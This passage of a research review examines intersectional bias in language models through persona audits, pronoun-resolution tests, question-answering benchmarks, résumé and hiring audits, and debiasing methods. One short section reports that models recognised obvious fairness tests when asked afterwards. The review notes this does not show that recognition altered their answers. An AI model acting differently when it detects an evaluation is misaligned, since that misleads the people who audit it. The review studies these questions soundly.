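No one knows which interactions a real model contains, so Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from three models' answers, keeping the single effects and removing the interactions. Any pair a method flagged in these datasets was a false alarm. They also added interactions of known size to see how many each method would find. The table gives the results for trait scores.

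| Method | Datasets with a false alarm | False alarms per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Usual rule, Freedman–Lane null | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive residual distance, Freedman–Lane null | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Changing the null almost eliminated the usual rule's false alarms, but the rule still missed two-thirds of the interactions because it measures distance from the average instead of from the sum. The rule found 43% of the fairly small interactions that pointed in the same direction as the sum, slightly more than the new test's 38%. It found none of the interactions of the same size that were perpendicular to the sum, while the new test found 53%.

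The 84% somewhat overstates how well the new test detects interactions, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, because they planted a kind of pattern that the test had already flagged in real answers. When they put the whole interaction into a single questionnaire item, the test found only 53% of cases. Separate regressions for each item found 97%, but about half of the flags they raised were false.

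The false alarm rate of 8.7% of datasets is above the 5% target, but the estimate is uncertain. In a larger check with 500 datasets per setting, the rate was between 2.6% and 7.0%.

Those results are for continuous scores, but the models answered in whole numbers. Rounding can create an interaction because whether effects add depends on the scale, as it did with teachers in GPT-2's sentences. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two labels adds 0.2. With one label, the score is 2.4, which still rounds to 2. With both, it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. HInter, a tool that looks for cases where two labels change the answer together but neither does alone, can therefore flag effects that simply add on the underlying score.

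On rounded data, the new test raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets. The figure rises to 40% if it includes flags for pairs in which rounding alone had created a detectable interaction, as the researchers' published plan implied it should. The other published methods they tried raised false alarms in at least 73% of datasets. Rounding also hid real effects. The new test found only about 30% of planted interactions that were as large as the typical spread of individual answers. A single flagged pair is therefore weak evidence of an interaction, and the absence of a flag does not show that the effects of two labels simply add.

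### Few interactions in the real answers

On the real trait scores, the new test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs per model, or 3.0%. The usual rule with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine pairs were on both lists. The usual rule had flagged 66 pairs per dataset when there were no interactions, so its 52 flags are not evidence of interactions in the models.

Gender identity and sexual orientation produced the most interactions in every model. Their 12 pairs made up less than 2% of the pairs tested but a third of all flags. Three of the 12 stood out, and the table shows how far the typical model's ratings departed from the additive prediction, in standard deviations.

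| Combination | Models with an interaction (of 13) | Extraversion | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender person and queer | 13 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Transgender person and heterosexual | 13 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Man and queer | 12 | −0.13 | +0.09 |

These departures have the same pattern of signs as the job counts, where an interaction in one group also affected the results for the others. To find out which pairs had an interaction of their own, Rahul and colleagues added a separate effect for queer transgender people to the regression. The interaction for queer men then disappeared in 8 of the 12 models. When they added an effect for queer men instead, the interaction for queer transgender people remained in all 13 models. So the unusual treatment seems to centre on transgender personas.

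The effects are small in practical terms. On an anxiety questionnaire with a range of 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender personas 0.28 points lower than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The test could detect such a small difference because it combined many ratings of hundreds of personas.

### Four versions of the same person

The personas in a group differ in many ways besides the two labels. For a stricter test, Rahul and colleagues made four versions of the same persona that differed only in those labels: a heterosexual man, a heterosexual transgender person, a queer man and a queer transgender person. Adding the ratings of the first and last versions and subtracting those of the other two isolates the interaction.

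They did the same with other labels, including Brahmin, traditionally the highest-ranking caste group, and Dalit, a name for people whom higher castes treated as untouchable. For comparison, they used two minor changes in age and class that they did not expect to interact. The sizes below combine the shifts across all the ratings.

| Labels changed | Typical size of interaction | Models clearly above the yardstick (of 13) |
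|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | yardstick |

The main audit had too little data to detect the interaction between caste and class. With 31 castes and communities and 6 classes, it averaged only about 54 personas per combination, and many combinations fell below the minimum of 50. In a separate comparison, most models rated a poor Dalit persona as more conscientious than the sum of the separate caste and class effects, and many rated the persona as less extraverted and less neurotic. The models disagreed on whether anxiety and depression were higher or lower than that sum. This comparison covers only two castes, so it does not show how class interacts with the other 29.

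Both large interactions may occur because the labels overlap. In the StereoTales stories, "transgender" led to "homosexual" in all ten languages. If a model already associates being transgender with being queer, adding the word "queer" changes little, and the two labels together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. "Woman" implies much less about sexual orientation, which would fit the smaller interaction in the second row. Likewise, a model may already associate being Dalit with being poor. Identity pairings would then cause the interactions. Rahul and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could check whether models with stronger pairings also show larger interactions.

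### What changed with the wording

Rahul and colleagues also tested 12 models on two rewordings of every prompt, which changed the scenes, questions and answer labels but not the identity labels. Ten models still showed interactions for at least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation with one rewording, and eight did with the other.

The direction of the effect was less stable. With the original wording, 7 of these 12 models gave queer transgender personas lower anxiety ratings than the sum predicts. Only 5 did so with one rewording, and only 1 with the other. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most of these models rate the combination differently from the sum, but not that they rate queer transgender people as less anxious than expected.

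When five of the models were retested on a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, about half of their flagged pairs reappeared. Some of the pairs that did not reappear may have been false alarms, but real interactions are also harder to detect in a sample half the size. Of the three main combinations, the two transgender ones reappeared in all five models and queer men in at least four. In all 13 models, the most influential scene shifted answers to individual questions more than the most influential identity label did.

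### Two biases that add are still two biases

When two biases simply add, a person in both groups still experiences both in full. If the effects in Gupta and colleagues' study add in this way, the most marginalised student still gets an explanation written 2.55 grades lower. Even when two biases interact in a way that reduces their combined effect, a person in both groups can still be worse off than everyone else.

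An interaction isn't necessarily harmful either. A model that rates a stranger as slightly more extraverted than expected doesn't obviously hurt anyone, and these ratings were not decisions about anyone. Rahul and colleagues describe their flagged pairs as candidates for closer study.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If two biases only add up, removing each one separately should also protect people with both identities. If they interact, a developer could remove the average bias against women and the average bias against Muslims and still leave a bias against Muslim women.

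### When one identity crowds out another

The audit measures the outcome of combining identities, not how a model arrives at it. Two other studies from August 2026 looked more closely at the process. In the survey experiment described at the start of this report, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models' errors about a person with two identities mostly resembled their errors about one of those identities.

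For each pair of identities, the researchers tested whether the direction of the model's error was closer to the sum of the two separate errors or to one of them alone. One alone was closer in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The test favors single errors because either one can be the closer match, so the researchers measured this advantage with simulated data. One error alone was still closer 40% of the time when the simulated errors added, and 84% of the time when the simulated model used only one identity. GPT-4o-mini's 78.4% is therefore close to the result expected if the model ignored the other identity, but the comparison cannot distinguish this from giving that identity a very small weight.

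With three identities, the full sum was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases. In the rest, one identity or a pair explained the error better, which is why the paper describes a budget of one to two dimensions. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to think more carefully did not help. One identity alone was the best match in 80% of cases originally, 83% when the researchers told the model to combine both identities, and 86% when they told it to reason step by step.

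Whether the models kept an identity had little to do with how much it influenced real people's answers. They kept the more influential identity only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. Across five models, they kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than the real answers warranted, religion 5 points less often and gender 12.5 points more often. The identities GPT-4o-mini dropped most often included Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish, while it kept "white" too often.

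In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, this neglect of race clearly began in pretraining. The pretrained version kept race 10.8 points too rarely, and turning it into an assistant changed that by less than a point. The study covers only American survey questions from 2017 to 2021, so other subjects and countries may give different results.

### Adding inside the model

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used identity cues instead of labels in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They had five models recommend five films after a conversation in which the user hinted at a race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning Kwanzaa (an African American holiday) or asking about playground games. Some conversations had two hints at each of two identities. For comparison, they replaced the hints at one or both identities with neutral remarks.

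They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a model calculates while processing text, at the end of each conversation. Subtracting the activations for the neutral conversation from those for one with hints gives an arrow that represents the hints' effect inside the model. They then tried to rebuild the arrow for two identities from the two single ones:

arrow for both ≈ α × arrow for race + β × arrow for gender

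Exact addition would give weights of 1 and 1, and ignoring gender would give 1 and 0. In Llama 3 8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so both identities clearly contributed to the combined arrow. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the average across all the models and pairs was 0.65 with both arrows and 0.44 with the better single one. The two arrows together left 30% to 42% of the combined arrow's length unexplained.

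Yan and colleagues stress that two arrows fitted better than one in every conversation. Adding a second arrow can never make this kind of fit worse, so the size of the improvement is better evidence. When they tried to rebuild the arrows from those in a different conversation with the same kinds of hints, the fit fell to about 0.10. If each identity had one fixed direction inside the model, the fit should have been much higher. The arrows that add together may therefore mostly reflect the content of the particular hints, such as a holiday or a game, and only partly an idea of who the user is.

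Yan and colleagues measured how much the recommendations changed by comparing the films' plot summaries with those of the films recommended after the neutral conversation. In the three models they tested for this, both kinds of hints together produced a change 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes each kind produced alone.

Some of this shortfall could come from the measure. Suppose any change of wording shifts the recommendations by 0.2, and each identity adds 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for each identity alone and 0.4 for both together. That is 33% below 0.6, the sum of the two separate differences, even though the identities' effects add perfectly, because the sum counts the effect of wording twice.

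Another test in the study avoids this double counting. The researchers counted films that fitted a stereotype of a race, gender or age group, then used the same four-way comparison as for the Indian personas. Only 3 of 180 comparisons showed a significant interaction. So the evidence that the models' behaviour falls short of the sum depends heavily on how researchers measure that behaviour.

A separate analysis compared specific groups. In Llama 3 8B, hints at a Black woman raised the share of films with a racial association by 22 percentage points, but the share with a gender association by only 3. Other combinations of race and gender raised the share with a gender association by 8 to 14 points. One reason may be that a list of five films has limited room for both. Such effects were rare. Across the five models, 12 of 405 comparisons were significant, and two models had none.

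### Fitting the results together

Both studies found that a second identity usually changes a model's output by less than it would alone. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's surveys, one identity dominated the answer, while in Yan and colleagues' conversations, both were detectable in the activations. These findings are compatible if models represent both identities but rely mainly on one when they answer. But the studies also used different tasks, and a label such as "Black" may affect a model differently from a mention of Kwanzaa.

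Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined both activations and answers in Mistral 7B, using the same Pew surveys as Rennard and Xypolopoulos. The study compared the distances between 169 combined groups in the model's activations with the differences between those groups' real answers. At the best locations in the model, the two agreed fairly well for combinations of age and party (a rank correlation of about 0.6), but much less for race and religion (0.2 to 0.3). Yet replacing the whole identity in a prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their average error. Mistral therefore seems to contain information about combined groups that its answers barely reflect. For race and religion, the activations may also lack some of that information.

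These results are harder to reconcile with the Indian audit. If models usually rely on one identity, interactions should appear in far more than 3% of pairs. The audit may have missed many small interactions, but the two studies also use different additive predictions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured each identity's effect in a prompt that named no other identity, while Rahul and colleagues measured it in descriptions that always named six identities.

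Suppose that each of two labels moves a rating by 10 points on its own, but that together they also move it by only 10, because the model uses one label for half of the personas and the other for the rest. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's method would predict a combined effect of 20 points, so the actual 10 would be a large departure. In the Indian personas, each label would seem to have an effect of 5 points, the sum would be 10, and the new test would find no interaction. A model could therefore pass the audit while using only one of each person's two labels. Running the audit again with personas that have only one label would show whether this is happening.

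## Whether associations change answers: pronouns, question answering and hiring

An association matters most when it changes how a model treats people. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argued in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a model's associations and its fairness can vary independently. Researchers had often assumed that weakening a model's stereotypes would also make it fairer.

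They imagined a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, and a program that classifies people's writing as positive, negative or neutral. Each group uses the name of another group as a negative word. Southerners, for example, use "northern" this way, so the program learns to associate "northern" with negative sentiment. If a developer removes that association, northerners don't benefit, because they never use the word, and the program classifies southerners' writing less accurately, because it can no longer use the word as evidence of negative sentiment.

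Removing the association would help northerners only if they used "northern" more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues found little support in the social sciences for assuming that groups generally refer to themselves more often or differently than others do. They also compared three measures of gender associations with performance gaps in widely used language models and found no correlation.

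Fairness here means that a system works equally well for the people who use it. In hiring, the concern is how a model treats the people described in its input. Cabello and colleagues review earlier studies that found little or no correlation between associations and this kind of fairness either, for example between associations in embeddings and how well models interpret sentences about women and men. But early measures of association often gave conflicting results, so the weak correlations may be due to noise in the measures.

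### Word lists and forced choices

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, did find a link between associations and decisions, using an association test and a closely matched decision test. They studied eight assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On standard tests, GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased. When a question gave no clue about which of two people had done something, 98% of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

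The association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two group names after each. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. The score adds the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means every word fits the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 on a list where it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

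In the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each of them one of two roles. When a married couple, Julia and Ben, were each to lead a workshop, one on weddings and the other on management, GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to suggest lower-status jobs for applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names.

To see whether associations and decisions were linked, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tests in a single prompt. When the association score was 1 point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high. Going from no association to the strongest possible one would raise a 50% chance of a stereotyped decision to 73%.

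The design makes a link between associations and decisions easy to find. GPT-4's own word list was in its context when it made the decision, so the link may only reflect consistency between its answers. The decisions also repeated the content of the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger evidence would come from changing an association and checking whether decisions change with it.

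The bias was also smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It said 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. When GPT-4 has to match two people to two roles, it cannot give a neutral answer, so even a slight preference can decide every case. All 21 stereotypes concern a single attribute, so the study does not show how GPT-4 decides about combinations of attributes.

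### Which worker "her" refers to

In *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of identity labels with a task that has a right answer. Their test set, WinoIdentity, uses 1,575 sentences from an older test of gender bias. Each sentence mentions two workers and uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR". In about half the sentences, including this one, grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to. In the rest, a reader also has to think about the situation.

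The researchers wrote each sentence with a male and a female pronoun, then added one of 25 identity labels before an occupation. The labels cover ten attributes, such as race, body type and wealth, and include both privileged groups ("White", "rich") and disadvantaged ones. The researchers labelled the worker the pronoun refers to ("the transgender nurse"), the other worker, or both, with a contrasting label for the second. Including the unlabelled versions, there were 245,700 prompts.

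Each prompt ends with words such as "The pronoun 'her' refers to the", and the researchers record the probability of each occupation coming next:

confidence = P(right occupation) − P(other occupation)

A confident, correct model scores close to 1, an undecided one scores about 0, and one that picks the wrong worker scores below 0. The disparity for an attribute such as wealth is the difference between the highest and lowest average confidence across the combinations of label and pronoun (rich with "he", rich with "she", poor with "he", poor with "she").

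Mistral 7B had the largest disparity with a label on the right worker, 0.40 for wealth, and had disparities above 0.20 for seven of the ten attributes. The weakest model, Pythia, stayed below 0.20 on all ten, but only because its confidence was low for nearly everyone. A small disparity can therefore mean that a model performs equally badly for all groups.

Arif Khan and colleagues found the greatest uncertainty for people with two disadvantaged identities in jobs that did not fit the stereotype. When the right answer was "mechanic" and the pronoun was female, Mistral's confidence averaged −0.065 without a label, −0.11 for a transgender mechanic and −0.24 for a gay one. These figures cannot establish an interaction without the same figures for male pronouns, which would show whether "gay" lowers confidence more for women than for men.

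Labels for privileged groups also lowered confidence, though usually by less. Someone who understood the sentence would ignore the word "White" before "nurse", since it doesn't affect the grammar. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that the models treat groups unequally and also seem to rely more on memorised sentences than on reasoning, so a small, irrelevant change makes them less confident. A model that relied on memorisation in this way would be unsuitable for decisions about people even if it treated every group alike.

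The table gives the results for sentences that grammar alone can settle, averaged over all the labels.

| Model | Correct: no label | Label on right worker | Labels on both | Confidence: no label | Label on right worker | Labels on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 94% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral | 93% | 87% | 93% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 77% | 89% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
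| Falcon 40B | 88% | 70% | 87% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 12B | 83% | 77% | 84% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Based on these numbers, much of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The score counts only the probability that the next word is the occupation. After a sentence about "the White nurse", a natural way to complete "refers to the" is "White nurse". The next word is then "White", so the probability of "nurse" falls even if the model has resolved the pronoun correctly.

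This would explain why labelling both workers reduced accuracy less than labelling one. When each label lowers the probability of its own occupation, the right occupation can still be the more probable one, by a smaller margin. With both workers labelled, accuracy returned to roughly its original level in every model except Llama 3, whereas two labels should do at least as much damage as one if labels disrupted reasoning. Labelling only the worker who is the wrong answer should also lower that answer's probability, and in the harder sentences it did make all five models more confident.

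The drop for privileged labels is therefore weak evidence of memorisation and may be mostly a probing artefact. Some of the disparity between groups could have the same cause, if models repeat "transgender" more readily than "cisgender". The researchers also tried adjectives such as "relaxed" and "confused" and found small disparities. For these, however, they compared only male with female pronouns, not one adjective with another. Adding the probability of "White nurse" to that of "nurse" would be a better correction.

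### Errors that need two changes

In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that appear only when two identity words change together. Their tool, HInter, swaps identity words in real texts, such as film reviews and court cases, using word pairs drawn from a collection of social media posts. It discards any new text whose grammar differs too much from the original's, then checks whether the model classifies the remaining texts differently from their originals.

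GPT-3.5 classified one film review as negative. Its answer stayed the same when either "British" was changed to "Pakistani" or "people" to "trans women", but switched to positive when both were changed. Souani and colleagues call this a hidden intersectional bias. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the texts with two changes produced a different answer from the original. Of these errors, 16.62% were hidden, which is about 2.4% of the two-change texts.

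The study uses "intersectional bias" loosely, for any change in the output when two identity words change, and it has no additive baseline. The output for a borderline text might also change after two neutral substitutions. Some tasks let a model assign several of 100 topics to a document, so a small change can easily alter the output. The swaps also do not always preserve meaning. In one example, a cartoon that was "so funny and cute" became "so funny and manly". Making two neutral substitutions in the same texts would show how many of the output changes are related to identity.

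### Questions that a model should refuse to answer

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark for bias in question answering. One text describes meeting a Black man and then a White woman, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version does not include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy drugs.

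The models usually answered "unknown" when they should, so few of their answers can show bias. If a model gets 98% of the 2,616 ambiguous questions about race and gender right, only about 52 wrong answers remain, spread over many combinations of race and gender. BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions also multiplies the bias in these answers by the error rate. If 36 of the 52 followed the stereotype, the bias among them would be 2 × 36/52 − 1, or 0.38, but the final score would be only 0.008. A model can therefore score near zero even when its few wrong answers are heavily biased.

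When the text contained the answer, the models were more accurate on questions about race and social class if the answer fitted a stereotype, but on questions about race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if it went against one. The models' answers, including the stereotyped ones, also varied when the researchers repeated the same question, so a single run can misrepresent a model.

Boufaied and colleagues removed questions about two people who differ in only one attribute and kept those about people who differ in both. This mixes the effects of the two attributes, as in Guo and Caliskan's embedding tests. The removed questions could have helped separate these effects.

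### Résumés scored by GPT-3.5

Hiring is a more realistic decision to study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Researchers usually audit such decisions by sending identical applications under different names, a method economists developed to test human employers.

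In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and gave each résumé a name that suggested a race and a gender. The last column in this table assumes an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

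| Applicants | Score compared with white men | Chance of being hired compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| Black women, if the effects only added | −0.080 | 0.0 points |
| Black women, actual | +0.379 | +1.7 points |

Race and gender clearly interacted. A name that suggested a Black person lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156. A Black woman therefore scored 0.459 points higher than the sum of the separate race and gender effects, a prediction the paper does not report. Judging from the reported p-values, this difference is roughly five times its standard error.

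On average, GPT-3.5 scored Black applicants only 0.074 points below white applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level, because the penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women partly cancelled out. An audit of race alone would therefore have missed most of these differences. Black women got the highest scores and Black men the lowest, contrary to the common expectation that the group with two disadvantaged identities fares worst.

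Names could explain some of the pattern. A name that suggests a Black man may also suggest a lower social class than one that suggests a Black woman. But if women's names signal race more weakly, that could only shrink the penalty, not turn it into a bonus.

The researchers later extended the study to four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below white men. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) also found that some systems in a simulation discriminated most strongly against Black men.

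### Hiring gaps that change direction

Gao and colleagues tested whether newer models have the same biases. They gave 14 models real job postings with pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, and asked the models to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table shows some of the results. Asterisks mark gaps that are significant at the 5% level.

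| Model | Release | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists had found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models did. Nine of them significantly favoured Black applicants, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models away from the biases in their pretraining text, overshot,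 and then moved towards neutrality.

The explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, so the claim of a reversal between generations depends on that one model. An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women, the opposite of the result here. The two studies used different résumés, names and questions, and perhaps different versions of the model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 also gave the answer "yes" for 91% of applicants, which left little room for differences. At least for gender, the apparent change between generations could depend partly on how the question is asked.

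A race gap near zero can also hide an interaction between race and gender, as the small average gap in the résumé scores did. Gao and colleagues gave applicants every combination of race and gender but reported the race gap and the gender gap separately. The same data could show whether the later models treat Black men differently from Black women.

A gap near zero also doesn't rule out an influence of names. GPT-5.4 mini made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs, or about 7%. It chose only the white applicant 871 times and only the Black applicant 904 times. Testing pairs with two white names would give a baseline for how often decisions differ when both names signal the same race.

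### Rating, deciding and ranking

Audits of hiring disagree even about which groups models favour. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format of the question was one reason. Martin Lukk had earlier found, in a study of charitable aid, that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but placed some of them lower when ranking requests side by side.

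Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, where a model judges how urgently patients need care. They took 12 applications in each field and put each under 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5 and gave a yes-or-no decision. The models also ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

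Some groups of four contained the same application under four names, one for each race. Others disguised the test by using applications of different quality. Across the disguised groups, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each list position, so neither quality nor position could systematically favour one race.

The three fields, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian each with white, and women with men) gave 36 planned contrasts. None was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, the results for Black applicants in the two formats differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

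To check that the audit could have found a difference, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit clearly detected the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the two smaller ones were close, but their intervals included zero, so a real audit with the same results would count them as no difference. The gaps Lukk reported were about as small as these two.

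### First on the list, and obviously a test

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. That is about twice the largest difference between demographic groups in the rankings (0.049). Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's verdict depends more on how researchers build the audit than on demographic bias. This remains uncertain because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. Still, an audit that always listed white applicants first could find a racial gap caused entirely by the order.

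One of the researchers' checks produced a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but Black names had ended up on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. After the researchers corrected for this, the wording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

The models also seemed to recognise obvious tests. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for.

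| What the four applicants were | Called a fairness test, from a list of options | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a detail such as a hobby | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different in quality, with names of the same race and gender | 74% | 5% |

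The last two rows show that the list of options suggested the answer to the models, which picked "fairness test" about as often when race did not vary. The descriptions they wrote themselves are therefore better evidence, and these indicate that the disguise worked.

When applications were identical, the models judged every group equal, whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. Ties are a sensible response to identical applications, so they do not show that the models were hiding a preference or that they had none. This common kind of comparison is therefore uninformative. The models were asked about the purpose of the task only after they had decided, so their replies cannot establish that they recognised the test while answering, or that recognising it changed their answers.

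### What the null results rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to assess how large a remaining bias could be. An ordinary test is used to show that a gap is not zero, while an equivalence test is used to show that it is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie within that margin. They set the margins to the sizes of the gaps in the aid study, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 positions in a ranking.

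In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants passed both tests. The data rule out an average gap above 0.084 points in ratings. After collecting 600 more groups of four, the researchers could also rule out an average gap above 0.052 positions in rankings. For rankings in lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a bias as large as the one in the aid study.

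A bounded null is compatible with a small gap. Black applicants received slightly higher ratings than white ones in both hiring (0.047 points) and lending (0.045 points), and each result would be significant on its own. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.0025, but with 36 contrasts a single result needs a p-value below about 0.0014 to pass the correction. A small preference for Black applicants in ratings is therefore quite possible.

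The figures are also averages over five models. One of them, Qwen3.5 397B, was also in Gao and colleagues' audit, where it favoured Black applicants by about 1 percentage point. If one model has a gap of 1 point and the other four have none, the average gap is 0.2 points, which is within the range that Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no results allow, so the two audits can both be right. With only 12 applications per field, there may also have been few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision.

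The null result is even weaker evidence about combined identities, because all 36 contrasts concern race or gender alone. If models rated Black men 0.05 points below white men and Black women 0.05 points above white women, the average racial gap would be zero, but the interaction (the difference between the two gaps) would be 0.10 points. An interaction has roughly twice the standard error of an average gap, so this audit would reliably detect one in the hiring ratings only if it were about 0.13 points or more.

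The audit also used names as its only identity cue, and the researchers did not measure how well the models inferred identity from them. Sancheti and colleagues' classifier could not tell men's from women's Asian names in Llama 2, and a model that does not detect a cue will appear fair whatever associations it has learned. Real applications may reveal identity in other ways, such as dialect, a photograph or membership of a Black women's professional group. Explicit labels would remove doubt about whether a model detected the identity, but would also make the test easier for the model to recognise.

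## Attempts to reduce intersectional bias

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce a model's bias by changing its training text, its internal numbers or the instructions it receives. Most methods target one attribute at a time, and researchers usually judge them by whether a bias score falls. A lower score can mean that the model has lost an association, or only that the test no longer detects it.

### Correcting one attribute at a time

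The invented counts of low-paid jobs can show how a correction succeeds for gender and for race but fails for a combination of the two. If the four groups are the same size, a developer can close the gender gap by raising both counts for men and lowering both counts for women by the same amount, then close the racial gap the same way.

| Low-paid jobs per 100 sentences (invented) | Original | Gender gap closed | Race gap closed too |
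|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 15.25 | 19.5 |
| White women | 16 | 10.75 | 15 |
| Black men | 14 | 19.25 | 15 |
| Black women | 29 | 23.75 | 19.5 |

Men and women now both average 17.25, as do white and Black people, so separate tests of gender and race would show no bias. But Black women still get low-paid jobs more often than white women and Black men do. The interaction is 19.5 − 15 − 15 + 19.5 = 9, the same as before the corrections. If the original count for Black women had been 20, the gender and race effects would have been purely additive, and the same two corrections would have left every group at 15.

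Correcting bias for each attribute separately therefore works when the biases add together. It might remove much of the bias if interactions between attributes are as rare as they seemed in the Indian audit by Rahul and colleagues.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested whether correcting for combinations directly helps. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech on Twitter and to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies. Their more successful method penalised a classifier during training if the share of true cases it found in a group differed from the share it found overall. The table gives these gaps for hate speech, where four attributes of the tweets' authors produced 80 overlapping groups. The corrected versions could lose up to 10% of their performance.

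| Correction | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Separate attributes only | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Attributes and all their combinations | 0.047 | 0.150 |

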